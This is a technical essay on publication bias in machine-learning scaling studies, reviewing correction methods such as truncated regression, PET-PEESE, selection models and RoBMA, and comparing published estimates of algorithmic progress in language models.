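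The threshold estimates have problems too. Among the 17 autism studies, with outliers included, the lowest score in each window starts at 0.96 for the smallest studies and drops to 0.77 around 44 people. It then rises to 0.92 for the studies of 48 and 67 people, and later falls from 0.91 to 0.70. These estimates mostly trace the individual results and do not resemble a publication standard that gradually relaxes.

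With so few scores, the lowest one is usually well above the real threshold, which makes the correction too strong. In the invented field from the previous section, true accuracy with 100 examples is 0.70, the noise is 0.05 and teams publish scores above 0.75, so the average published score is 0.776. If there are ten published studies, the lowest score averages 0.753, and using that as the threshold gives a corrected accuracy of 0.69. If there are only two, the lower score averages 0.764, and the corrected accuracy is 0.58.

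The error is proportional to the noise, so it would be largest for small studies. That could make the corrected curve too steep and its limit too high. Fitting all the sample sizes jointly reduces the effect, but nobody has shown by how much.

A sharp cut-off is also a strong assumption. Suppose instead that the chance of publication doubles with every five points of accuracy over the range of scores that occur. If unselected scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the published scores do as well, with the same σ and a mean that is higher by

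(ln 2/0.05) × σ²

That is 14 points when σ is 0.10 and less than one point when σ is 0.025. Published accuracy could fall steeply with sample size without the spread at each size showing any sign of selection. The identifiability result does not cover this case, and Saidi and colleagues leave gradual thresholds to future work.

To make real data fit a sharp threshold better, they treat studies with scores in roughly the bottom tenth as outliers and drop them. If publication is equally likely for every score above that cutoff, the remaining scores still follow the truncated bell curve, and dropping the others only makes the estimate less precise. If the chance of publication keeps rising above the cutoff, the bias remains. The choice of a tenth is arbitrary in either case, and the dropped studies are some of the few published examples of low-scoring work, which usually goes unpublished.

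The assumption that one curve fits a whole field seems the hardest to defend. The ADHD review includes one study of 929 people with an accuracy of 0.54 and another of 1,177 people with an accuracy of 0.90. At those sizes, the model allows a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points and overfitting of at most 3.3 points, so it can't explain a gap of 36 points. The corrected ADHD limit of 0.59 is also below the scores of seven of the nine studies with more than 400 people, and its interval extends down to 0.50, the lowest value the search permits.

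The studies must differ in patients, scanners, methods or leakage. An analyst could allow for this by adding a between-study variance to the noise, as in a random-effects model. Selection would then bias the results of even large studies. If true accuracies vary between studies with a standard deviation of five points, and teams publish only when they beat the average, published accuracy stays four points too high even with unlimited data. An analyst who assumed that the bias vanishes as studies grow would overestimate the learning curve's limit by those four points.

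Leakage that inflates scores equally at every sample size has the same effect, and Saidi and colleagues say their model does not cover it. Either problem could have produced the high limit for autism.

### Adapting the method to language models

For language models, the scale variable would usually be compute, and the noise would need a different formula. A model that gets 80% right on a 1,000-question benchmark has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, however much compute went into training it. Differences between teams in data and training methods probably shift scores by more than that. The c/√n term should become a sampling error based on the number of questions, plus a separate variance for teams or model families.

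This changes what selection does to the curve. With a fixed threshold and constant noise, the slope of the published curve is

true slope × (published variance/unselected variance)

The ratio is between 0 and 1, so selection can flatten the curve but can't make it slope downwards. An analyst of language models therefore can't rely on a falling curve to reveal the problem, as it did in brain imaging. A gently rising curve might result from slow progress or from unpublished failures.

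Overfitting also needs a new term. Reusing a benchmark inflates scores by an amount that depends on its number of questions and how often developers checked them, and neither has to change with compute. If the inflation is the same at every scale, it adds directly to A, and forecasters can't separate it from the limiting performance using published scores on that benchmark. That is worse for them than confusing α with ζ, which doesn't affect the estimated limit. Larger models may also memorise more of any test questions that leaked into their training text, which would make the inflation grow with scale and look like progress. Testing the same models on newly written questions would help to measure the inflation.

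The threshold would have to depend on release date as well as scale, because a score that was impressive two years ago may not justify a release today. Estimating it requires many models of similar compute and age, including some weak ones. If the outcome is loss, the threshold is an upper limit, so the correction has to raise the published average instead of lowering it.

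## Other corrections for publication bias and how well they work

Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics use more general corrections for publication bias. These corrections rely mainly on two warning signs. Imprecise studies may report better results than precise ones, or a literature may contain too few statistically insignificant results. Both signs are hard to interpret in scaling studies.

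### Funnel plots and Egger's test

A funnel plot shows each study's estimate against its standard error (SE). Precise studies cluster near the true value and imprecise ones scatter to both sides, so a complete literature forms a symmetrical funnel. If imprecise studies with poor results are missing, the wide end of the funnel has a gap on one side. Egger's test checks for this with a regression that weights each study by 1/SE²:

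estimate = intercept + slope × SE

A slope of zero means the funnel is symmetrical. Haghnejad and Farahati's rule of thumb is that a statistically significant slope between 1 and 2 in absolute value indicates substantial selection, and a larger one indicates severe selection. They warn that real differences between studies, weak methods or chance can also make a funnel asymmetrical.

In a learning curve, the number of examples affects both accuracy and precision. Suppose that true accuracy is A + αn^(−0.5) and the standard error is c/√n. Then n^(−0.5) equals SE/c, and

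accuracy = A + (α/c) × SE

This has the same form as Egger's equation, with a slope of α/c, even though every team has published its results. In the invented field from earlier, where true accuracy is 0.80 − n^(−0.5) and noise is 0.5/√n, the slope is −2. By the rule of thumb, that would count as substantial selection *against* good results.

Now suppose that teams publish only scores above 0.75. With equal numbers of published studies at 25, 100, 400 and 2,500 examples, the slope is about −0.07. The funnel looks symmetrical even though 93% of the smallest studies are unpublished, because the effect of selection almost exactly cancels the effect of learning.

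Adding a learning term to the regression would barely help, because n^(−0.3) and n^(−0.5) have a correlation of 0.99 across those four sample sizes. If the true exponent is −0.5, no regression can separate the two effects. Truncated regression has the same problem with overfitting.

Language model benchmarks create a different problem. If every model answers the same 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points at 50% accuracy and 0.9 at 90%. Precision varies little, and only because accuracy does, so the funnel plot is asymmetric even when no results are missing. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (Schimmack, 2026) left regression tests of this kind out of its main comparison, partly because they need notable variation in precision.

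A funnel plot of exponents makes more sense, since an exponent has its own standard error, but most scaling papers do not report that error. A study that covers a narrow range of scales will have a larger standard error, and if the true curve bends, its exponent may differ from those of other studies even without publication bias.

### Trim-and-fill and PET-PEESE

Trim-and-fill corrects an average by making the funnel symmetrical. The analyst removes the most extreme studies on the crowded side, finds the centre of the rest, then restores the removed studies and adds a mirror image of each. Suppose five equally precise studies report exponents of 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.18, and the method trims the top two. The centre of the rest is 0.10, so the mirror images are 0.04 and 0.02, and the average falls from 0.128 to 0.10. If the two highest exponents came from tasks that really scale faster,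 the two invented studies cancel out a real difference. Moss and De Bin (2020), in *Modelling Publication Bias and p-Hacking*, also object that trim-and-fill is not a genuine statistical model.

PET-PEESE uses the intercept of Egger's regression, which is the predicted result of a study with no sampling error. The analyst first tests whether the intercept differs from zero (PET, the precision-effect test). If it does not, the intercept is the corrected estimate. If it does, the analyst refits the regression with SE² in place of SE and uses the new intercept (PEESE), because PET tends to underestimate effects that are not zero.

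For a learning curve, no sampling error means unlimited data, so the intercept estimates the limiting performance, which is 0.80 in the invented field. From the published averages, PET gives 0.780 and PEESE gives 0.779. These are only about two percentage points too low, mostly because the studies with 2,500 examples, whose simple average is also 0.780, get 83% of the weight. An analyst could not learn from either method that the true accuracy with 25 examples is 0.60.

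### Selection models

Selection models describe the publication process directly. Moss and De Bin imagine an editor who accepts a study with a probability w(p) that depends on its p-value, which measures how surprising the result would be if there were no effect. The distribution of published results is then

published density ∝ original density × w(p)

In Hedges's 1992 version, w(p) is constant within bands of p-values, with cut-offs at values such as 0.01 and 0.05. A common simplification has one cut-off and three parameters: the average effect, the heterogeneity, and the relative chance that a nonsignificant result gets published. The analyst finds the parameter values that make the published results most probable. A sudden drop in the number of results just past the cut-off is evidence of selection, and the size of the drop helps estimate how many results are missing.

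Truncated regression is the extreme case of a selection model, in which results below the threshold have no chance of publication. Other selection models are more flexible, but the analyst still has to know roughly where the cut-off is. Statistical significance is a poor guess in scaling research. On a test with 1,000 questions and four answer choices, a model that scores 28% is significantly better than chance, but hardly anyone would publish the result for that reason. The relevant cut-off might instead be the neatness of a curve or the previous record, which changes whenever a new model beats it.

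Haghnejad and Farahati describe two methods by Andrews and Kasy for estimating the publication probabilities, one of which uses replications. For example, if independent evaluators retested every published model with an equally precise test, they might find 40 cases where the original score passed the cut-off and the retest failed, and 10 where the reverse happened. Without selection, the two outcomes should be equally common, so these counts would imply that passing scores were about four times as likely to be published as failing ones. This seems the most promising selection method for AI benchmarks, provided the evaluators choose which models to retest without regard to the expected result.

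Andrews and Kasy's other method needs only the published studies, and compares those with different levels of precision. It assumes that true effects are unrelated to precision, so it can't be used on learning curves.

Selection models also work less well when researchers rework a result until it passes a significance test, a practice known as p-hacking. Moss and De Bin model p-hacking separately because it changes results instead of hiding them. A team that keeps tuning its new AI model until it beats a baseline is doing something similar.

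### Model averaging

Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) combines several corrections. The fuller version fits 36 models, covering every combination of an average effect or none, heterogeneity or none, and nine treatments of bias (none, six selection models, PET and PEESE). It weights each model by how well it predicted the data. If two models start out equally credible and the data are four times as probable under the first, their weights become 80% and 20%. If their estimates of an exponent are 0.05 and 0.10, the combined estimate is 0.06.

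Averaging over RoBMA's 36 models protects an analyst who would otherwise have picked one bad model, but it does not help if all the models share a mistake. None of them includes a learning curve, so RoBMA would have to treat the effect of sample size as publication bias or unexplained variation. An analyst would need to add scale to every model, and would then still have to separate its effect from publication bias.

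### Tests against replications

The most direct test compares a corrected meta-analysis with a replication that many laboratories commit to reporting whatever the result. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of this kind on 15 psychology topics. The meta-analytic estimates were on average nearly three times as large as the replication results, and significantly larger for 12 topics. Correcting them with trim-and-fill, PET-PEESE or a three-parameter selection model did not meaningfully improve the agreement.

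That result counts strongly against all three corrections only if publication bias caused the gap between the meta-analyses and the replications. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, tested this with 13 of the meta-analyses. They discarded every statistically significant result in the expected direction, as if publication bias could explain them all. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17 on a standardised scale, but 62% of the meta-analyses still gave a larger effect than the replication did. Publication bias in favour of significant results therefore probably cannot explain the whole gap, although this assumes that the remaining results were not selected for size.

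Small differences in method may explain some of the gap between original studies and their replications. Lewis and Frank's first replication of an experiment on learning categories found an effect of 0.17, compared with 1.49 in the original. After they removed several minor differences in procedure, their final replication found 0.71. A correction for publication bias cannot account for such differences, and a new AI model will often differ from the published ones much more than these experiments differed from each other.

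Li, Tan and colleagues assumed that positive, statistically significant results were 4.70 times more likely to be published than other results. They took this selection ratio from an earlier estimate for developmental psychology and multiplied the weight of each of the other results by it. They then forecast the results of two large replications with infants. The researcher who made the forecasts could not see the replication results.

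| | Preference for baby talk | Preference for helpful characters |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates | 51 | 138 |
| Replication estimates | 104 | 33 |
| Forecasts that were too high, uncorrected | 89.4% | 60.6% |
| Forecasts that were too high, corrected | 52.9% | 54.5% |
| Average error, uncorrected | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Average error, corrected | 0.28 | 0.81 |

An unbiased forecast would be too high about half the time. The correction worked very well for baby talk but did little for helpful characters. In the latter case, the replication sites varied for reasons the recorded study characteristics did not capture.

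Estimating selection from the published studies alone can also make the estimate worse, as it did in the baby-talk literature. The uncorrected average was 0.69, and a selection model fitted to those studies raised it to 0.92, but the replication found about 0.35. The assumed ratio worked much better here, though it came from only five meta-analyses and could easily have been wrong.

### Tests in varied literatures

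Schimmack simulated 5,184 conditions that varied the size and spread of the true effects, the number of studies and the form of selection. In the conditions with selection, about 70% of nonsignificant results were missing. Averaged over all conditions, none of the six tests for publication bias detected it at least 80% of the time, the conventional standard. The table shows how often the one-step selection model detected it.

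| Simulated literature | 100 studies | 1,000 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp cut-off, no false positives | 77% | 95% |
| Gradual selection, no false positives | 37% | 67% |
| Gradual selection, 20% of significant results false | 12% | 21% |

Adding studies helps far less when the model assumes the wrong form of selection. The model's 95% confidence intervals for the amount of selection contained the true value only about half the time, although they did much better when effects were similar and the cut-off was sharp. In one example, the true average effect was zero. Selection raised the published average to 0.13, and the correction raised it further, to 0.17.

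Schimmack recommends z-curve, which uses the strength of the significant results to estimate how many nonsignificant ones there should be. In his simulations, its intervals contained the true value 97% of the time. He helped to develop z-curve and reused a simulation design from its earlier validation, so the comparison may favour it. His finding that the tests performed poorly in general is harder to dismiss, since z-curve's own test also lacked power. Most scaling papers do not provide the significance tests that z-curve needs.

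*Publication bias examined in meta-analyses from psychology and medicine* (van Aert, Wicherts and van Assen, 2019) tested only groups of studies with similar true effects, because the methods work poorly when true effects vary. Only 3.8% of the groups from meta-analyses in the journal *Psychological Bulletin* qualified. A collection of scaling results from different tasks and model families would almost certainly be too varied to qualify.

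### Why two large surveys disagree

*Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine, environmental sciences, psychology, and economics* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2024) applied RoBMA to over 68,000 meta-analyses. The overestimation factor in the last column is the average uncorrected effect divided by the average corrected effect.

| Field | Meta-analyses | Median estimates in each | Median effect, uncorrected | Median effect, corrected | Overestimation factor |
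|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 67,386 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 1.62 |
| Environmental sciences | 199 | 26 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 1.78 |
| Psychology | 605 | 18 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 1.39 |
| Economics | 327 | 66 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 2.16 |

In *Estimating publication bias in meta-analyses of peer-reviewed studies*, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020) estimated much milder publication bias. They sampled 63 meta-analyses of at least 40 studies each and found an overall selection ratio of 1.17 (95% interval 0.93 to 1.47). The ratio was 1.02 in top medical journals, 1.54 in top psychology journals and 4.70 in a database of developmental psychology, the source of Li, Tan and colleagues' ratio. Only about 10% of the meta-analyses had a ratio above 3.

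The two surveys measure different things, but that cannot fully explain why their results differ. If half of all results in a field are significant, and those are 1.17 times as likely to be published as the rest, they make up only 54% of published results. Selection that weak would not normally double an average effect.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each method counts as bias. Mathur and VanderWeele looked for a preference for significant results in the expected direction. RoBMA also includes PET-PEESE, so it can attribute larger effects in small studies to publication bias even when the effects are real. Bartoš and colleagues acknowledge that genuine heterogeneity can produce this pattern, but argue that it is less likely to explain it across thousands of meta-analyses.

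The overestimation factor uses a simple average as its baseline, which gives tiny studies as much weight as huge ones. An ordinary meta-analysis would already have given the tiny ones less weight, so some of the apparent inflation may come from the weighting.

Mathur and VanderWeele also required 40 studies per meta-analysis, while the typical medical meta-analysis in the larger survey had five estimates. This may contribute to the different results, but Bartoš and colleagues found that overestimation was stable or only somewhat lower in larger meta-analyses, so size alone probably doesn't explain them.

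Neither survey covers machine learning, so it would be a mistake to apply a ratio of 1.17 or an overestimation factor of 2 to scaling laws. Mathur and VanderWeele suggest that including results other than a paper's headline findings may greatly reduce the bias. For scaling laws, that means collecting the minor benchmarks and failed runs in appendices as well as the headline curve.

### Assuming a degree of selection

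An analyst who cannot estimate the strength of selection from the data can run a sensitivity analysis, which means assuming several strengths and checking at which ones the conclusion fails. This does not require a standard error for every study or a precise publication threshold, but the analyst must be able to sort results into favourable and unfavourable ones.

Suppose that 80 of 100 published curves scale cleanly. If clean curves are r times as likely to be published as the others, each of the 20 other curves stands for r times as many experiments as a clean one does. The true share of clean curves is therefore

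80/(80 + 20r)

The same weights can correct an average exponent. Suppose also that the clean curves have an average exponent of 0.12, the others average 0.02, and all the estimates are equally precise.

| Selection ratio r | True share of clean curves | Unpublished curves, if all clean ones were published | Average exponent | Reducible error left after a thousandfold scale-up, at that exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
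| 1 | 80% | 0 | 0.100 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 20 | 0.087 | 55% |
| 4 | 50% | 60 | 0.070 | 62% |
| 10 | 29% | 180 | 0.049 | 71% |

The claim that most curves scale cleanly fails once r reaches 4. With only 100 curves, sampling error alone gives the published share a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%, so that threshold could be anywhere between 2.5 and 6.5. An r of about 6.3 would reduce the published 80% to 39%, the share of downstream tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho found predictable.

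The number of unpublished curves implied by a ratio helps to judge whether the ratio is plausible. Sixty unpublished curves would be unsurprising in a busy field, but hard to believe for a type of model that only three companies can afford to train.

For a worst-case estimate, the analyst ignores all the clean curves, as Lewis and colleagues did with significant results. The average exponent is then 0.02, and 87% of the reducible error remains after a thousandfold scale-up. If a forecast still holds with that exponent, this kind of selection cannot overturn it. The calculation assumes, however, that the 20 published curves are typical of the unpublished ones. If teams hide their worst failures and publish only the mild ones, the true average exponent could be lower than 0.02.

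Schimmack objects that critics can dismiss a sensitivity analysis by calling the assumed selection unrealistic. That is a fair complaint about any single ratio, and a good reason to report the tipping point so that readers can debate whether selection was that strong. Haghnejad and Farahati cite a similar recommendation from McShane and others to use selection models to explore different forms and degrees of bias, not to produce one corrected number.

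### Which tool to use

| Available evidence | Reasonable tool | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and sample size from many studies of one task | Truncated regression, alongside the average of the largest studies | Confusing learning with overfitting |
| Exponents with reliable standard errors from similar tasks | Funnel plot and Egger's test, as a warning only | Mistaking real differences for bias |
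| The same, with some very precise studies | PET-PEESE; trim-and-fill only as a rough check | Removing real differences between tasks |
| A known cut-off, with published results on both sides | Selection model | Assuming the wrong form of selection |
| Several plausible forms of bias and enough studies to compare them | RoBMA, with scale added to every model | A mistake that all the models share |
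| Independent retests of published models | Andrews and Kasy's replication method | Retests that differ from the original test |
| Missing standard errors or an unknown publication rule | Sensitivity analysis with a range of selection ratios | Published failures that are milder than the hidden ones |

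## Estimating algorithmic progress from published results

AI forecasts often multiply the growth of compute by a rate of algorithmic progress. Nobody can observe that rate directly, so researchers infer it from how much better newer models perform at a given scale. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides an influential estimate. It fits published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months.

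### Adding time to the scaling law

Ho and colleagues start from Hoffmann's loss formula and let both penalties shrink with time t, in years since a reference date:

L = E + (A/N^a) × e^(−a′t) + (B/D^b) × e^(−b′t)

The new coefficients a′ and b′ describe how fast better methods reduce each penalty when the model and its training data stay the same size. A later model therefore performs as if it were larger or had more data. Its effective data and effective size are

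D × e^((b′/b)t) and N × e^((a′/a)t)

Effective compute is the compute that a developer with the reference year's methods would need to reach the same loss. Because compute is about 6 × N × D, the two growth rates add up, and

halving time = ln 2/(a′/a + b′/b)

The preprint's coefficients are a = 0.068, a′ = 0.004, b = 0.040 and b′ = 0.036. These give growth rates of 0.06 a year for model size and 0.90 for data, which add up to 0.96. That gives a halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report 8.4 months, the median over many resamples of the data.

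The estimate that almost all the progress came from better use of data, rather than of model size, is unreliable, because a′ tends to fall whenever b′ rises from one resample to the next. Only their combined effect is reasonably stable. The halving time is also sensitive to small errors, because it is a ratio of small numbers. Lowering b from 0.040 to 0.030 would barely change a plot of losses, but it would raise the growth rate for data from 0.90 to 1.20.

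### Which models entered the data

Researchers have tested language models on the same three collections of text for years: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank. Ho and colleagues gathered about 410 models from 226 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They could use a model only if they knew its loss, publication date, size and amount of training data. They left out models that look up text while answering and models trained on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), because these probably scale differently. Their main analysis includes at most three models from any paper.

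One of the rules selects models by their results. When a paper presented ten or more models, Ho and colleagues gave priority to those with the lowest loss in their category. This makes sense for tracking each year's best methods, but it adds a second round of selection on top of any by the original teams when they decided what to publish.

Leakage seems to have had little effect on the estimated halving time. About 85% of the models had trained on the benchmark's training text but not its test text, about 2% had trained on neither, and the rest had trained on both. Fitting only the first group gave a halving time of 5.7 months, close to the 6.1 months for the full data in the same version of the paper.

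The effect of better training text is harder to dismiss. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data cut a model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.) They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress cuts perplexity by about 10%, so this one change had the same effect as nearly four years of progress. They expect it affected only a few models in the dataset, but acknowledge their formula cannot separate better data from better algorithms.

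### Choosing an equation

Ho and colleagues compared 15 equations, each with six strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps coefficients small. The equations differ in what the three benchmarks share and in whether progress shifts the curve or changes its exponents. They tested each equation by repeatedly fitting it to all the models but one and predicting the result for the one left out.

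The equation they preferred gives each benchmark its own multipliers, uses the same exponents and rates of progress for all three, and sets E to zero. It explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Another equation predicted slightly better, but it had two more parameters and a separate rate of progress for each benchmark. Preferring a single rate is defensible because most forecasters want one.

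The test was not very demanding, though. Equations whose exponents change over time explained between 88% and 91% of the variation, so it is hard to tell from the data whether the curve shifts or gets steeper. The two possibilities lead to very different predictions for models much larger than those in the data. Leaving out one model at a time also keeps other models from the same paper in the fit, and errors for models from the same paper have a correlation of about 0.45.

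### Why the interval widened

The preprint gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, while the conference version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The preprint's interval covers only the uncertainty within the preferred equation. The conference version's interval is wider, despite its lower confidence level, mainly because it also covers the choice of equation.

An appendix to the conference version allows a fairer comparison. The intervals in this table appear to be 95% intervals throughout.

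| | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 months (4.5–14.3) | 6.1 months (2.4–14.8) |
| Several equations pooled | 7.8 months (1.5–17.6) | 7.5 months (0.9–24.6) |

Ho and colleagues rechecked their data and corrected some errors between the preprint and the conference version. They also changed which specifications they pooled. The preprint pooled the ten that predicted best, which could include the same equation several times with different regularisation, whereas the conference version pools one specification of each equation.

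A forecaster who does not know which equation is right is better off using the wider interval, which corresponds to compute savings of 1.5× to 64× a year. Even that range leaves out some choices in the analysis. When Ho and colleagues counted every token a model saw in training, including repeats, the preferred equation's halving time fell from 6.1 months to 3.0. A more direct check, which tracked the compute that later models used to match two older ones, gave halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months.

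### When better methods and bigger datasets go together

The time trend assumes that every team in a given year has equally good methods. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that this is implausible, and that the estimate is biased if the quality of a team's methods is related to how much compute or data it uses.

The argument is easiest to follow with data as the only input and E set to zero. The true relationship is then

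ln L = ln B − b × ln D − b′t − bq

where q is how far a team's methods are above or below the trend, and nobody observes it. Suppose that, among models of the same date, q rises by k for each unit increase in ln D, and that ln D grows by g a year. A fit that leaves out q will find

estimated b = b × (1 + k)

estimated b′ = b′ − b × k × g

If k is positive, teams with more data also have better methods, and the fit gives data the credit for both. Because datasets grow over time, it then attributes too much of the improvement over the years to data and too little to progress. With r = b′/b as the true rate of progress,

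estimated rate = (r − kg)/(1 + k)

Progress therefore looks too slow when k is positive and too fast when k is negative. For example, suppose that datasets double every year and that better methods also double effective data every year. The estimated gain from methods is then 1.5× a year if k is 0.25 and 3.2× if k is −0.25, instead of the true 2×.

Whitfill thinks the correlation between a team's quality and the size of its dataset could be positive or negative. The teams with the largest datasets may also have the most skilled engineers, or a team with better methods may need less data to beat its competitors. He simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho's data and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5, too low by a factor of 2.7, and 93% with a correlation of −0.5, too high by a factor of 2.1. The size of these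 errors depends on how much quality varies between teams, which Whitfill had to assume.

He also tentatively estimates the actual bias. The data exponent is about 0.37 in controlled experiments and about 0.04 in Ho's fit. Dividing b′ by the larger exponent makes estimated progress nine times slower, so the compute needed for a given performance would halve every six years instead of every eight months.

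That figure is probably much too large. For selection alone to turn 0.37 into 0.04, k would have to be about −0.9, so a team with ten times the data would have methods about eight times less efficient. Whitfill's formula would then imply that methods got worse over time if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, and datasets grew far faster than that. Part of the gap between the exponents must therefore have other causes. One is that Ho's equation, like Kaplan's, leaves out the limiting loss E, which shrinks b and b′ by about the same factor and has little effect on their ratio. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and notes that the two exponents could differ for many reasons.

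His objection concerns which teams train which models, so it would apply even if every team published every result. But publication bias can create the same problem. Suppose that in one year, teams have either small or large datasets and either good or ordinary methods, with equal numbers of teams in each of the four combinations. Quality and data are then unrelated. If only the teams with small datasets *and* ordinary methods miss the selection threshold, the published models have a correlation of −0.5 between quality and data, the same correlation at which the rate of progress doubled in Whitfill's simulation. The two biases add up if teams with better methods also choose to use less data, and partly cancel if the leading teams have both the best methods and the most data.

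### Improvements that depend on scale

Ho's preferred equation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They chose the methods and the compute themselves, which avoids the kind of selection Whitfill describes.

They first changed one component at a time in a small transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. The largest gains, from better normalisation (a step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range) and a better optimizer, were only about 1.9× each. The gains also did not multiply when combined. Four changes that should together have given a 3.43× gain gave only 1.33×. Even with generous allowances from other papers for better data and other untested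 changes, the total stayed below 100×. Ho's fit implies 22,000× between 2014 and 2023, though Ho and colleagues caution that they never directly observed a gain even half that large.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. As compute grew, the reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. When two curves have different exponents, the saving from switching between them depends on scale. Setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM trained with compute C could be replaced by a transformer at a saving proportional to

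C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the saving about 1.9 times larger. The next table shows what this implies for a leading model in 2023, which used about 10^22 operations.

| Change | Extrapolated compute saving |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× |
| From Kaplan's to Hoffmann's balance of model size and data | 3.7× |
| Changes whose benefit does not depend on scale | 2.6× |
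| All together | about 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this total, and for 91% of the 6,930× total at the larger compute of 2025. For a model trained with 10^16 operations, the total might be only 20×.

A single rate of algorithmic progress may therefore not exist. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same modern methods. These models become about 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2×, which implies no progress at all. The apparent progress against LSTMs comes entirely from using more compute with an architecture that scales better.

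The size of these effects is much less certain. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so the result for 2023 is an extrapolation of about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360× to between 485× and 35,860×, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 operations. LSTMs have also received little tuning at large scale, and better settings might narrow the gap.

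Ho and colleagues also estimated the transformer's benefit, and their fit gives 8.4× at 10^22 operations, about a fortieth of Gundlach's 352×. Their formula gives both architectures the same exponents, so it can't represent a benefit that grows steadily with scale, as Gundlach's does. Almost no published results exist for LSTMs at that scale, so neither figure has much direct support.

### Later estimates and catch-up progress

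In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho has since reassessed the evidence. He accepts that Whitfill's argument could be devastating for the 2024 estimate. He finds scale dependence plausible but thinks Gundlach extrapolates too far. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability now falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this includes post-training, the further training that, for example, teaches a general text predictor to reason before it answers.

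*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress from the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It divides the growth in task length by the effect of compute on task length when methods stay fixed, then subtracts the growth in compute. The result is algorithmic progress of about 3.5× a year. Holding methods fixed is a good answer to Whitfill's objection, but the paper estimates the effect of compute from only two model families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

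*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one measure of capability. It separates the fall in compute needed for a given capability from the rise in capability with a given amount of compute. The fall in compute describes catch-up progress, in which developers reproduce what a larger model could already do. Scher (2025), cited by Epoch AI, estimated catch-up progress by tracking the least compute needed to reach each level of capability over time. The resulting rate is much higher than the 2024 estimate.

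| Estimate | Compute saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | 2–40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2–50× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| Scher, median estimate | 16× | – |
| Scher, overall guess | 20× | 2–200× |

Catch-up progress should be faster than progress at the frontier, partly because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, which was trained this way, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the original's training compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it does not by itself let anyone exceed the best model at the same compute.

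Catch-up estimates can also be too high because of how researchers choose the models. As a check on its main method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* follows models that used less compute than any earlier model of similar capability. This is the record rule again, and it favors models whose compute was underestimated. If 50 models are equally efficient but the estimates of their compute are typically off by a factor of two, the first estimate will usually be nearly five times the lowest, even with no progress. Short gaps between releases inflate the estimates further. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that is a 240-million-fold saving.

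Better data may explain much of the remaining progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and open training datasets from 2019 to 2025, and found that improvements in data contributed more than improvements in the models. Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets experimentally, so better data could well account for part of the gap between their total and Ho's.

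The disagreement matters for forecasts of whether AI research could keep accelerating without additional compute or human researchers. Tadepalli (2026) models this question in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and research keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations. This happens in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. He notes that existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

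### Multiplying compute growth by algorithmic progress

Suppose training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the historical rate that Ho and colleagues cite. In three years it grows 64-fold. A forecaster multiplies this by the gain from three years of algorithmic progress to get the growth in effective compute.

| Reading of the evidence | Compute saving per year | Effective compute after three years |
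|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, halving every 8 months | 2.8× | 1,400× |
| The slow end of their interval, 22 months | 1.5× | 200× |
| The fast end, 2 months | 64× | 17 million× |
| Whitfill's tentative ninefold correction | 1.1× | 90× |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 64,000× |
| No new methods, measured against today's transformers | 1× | 64× |

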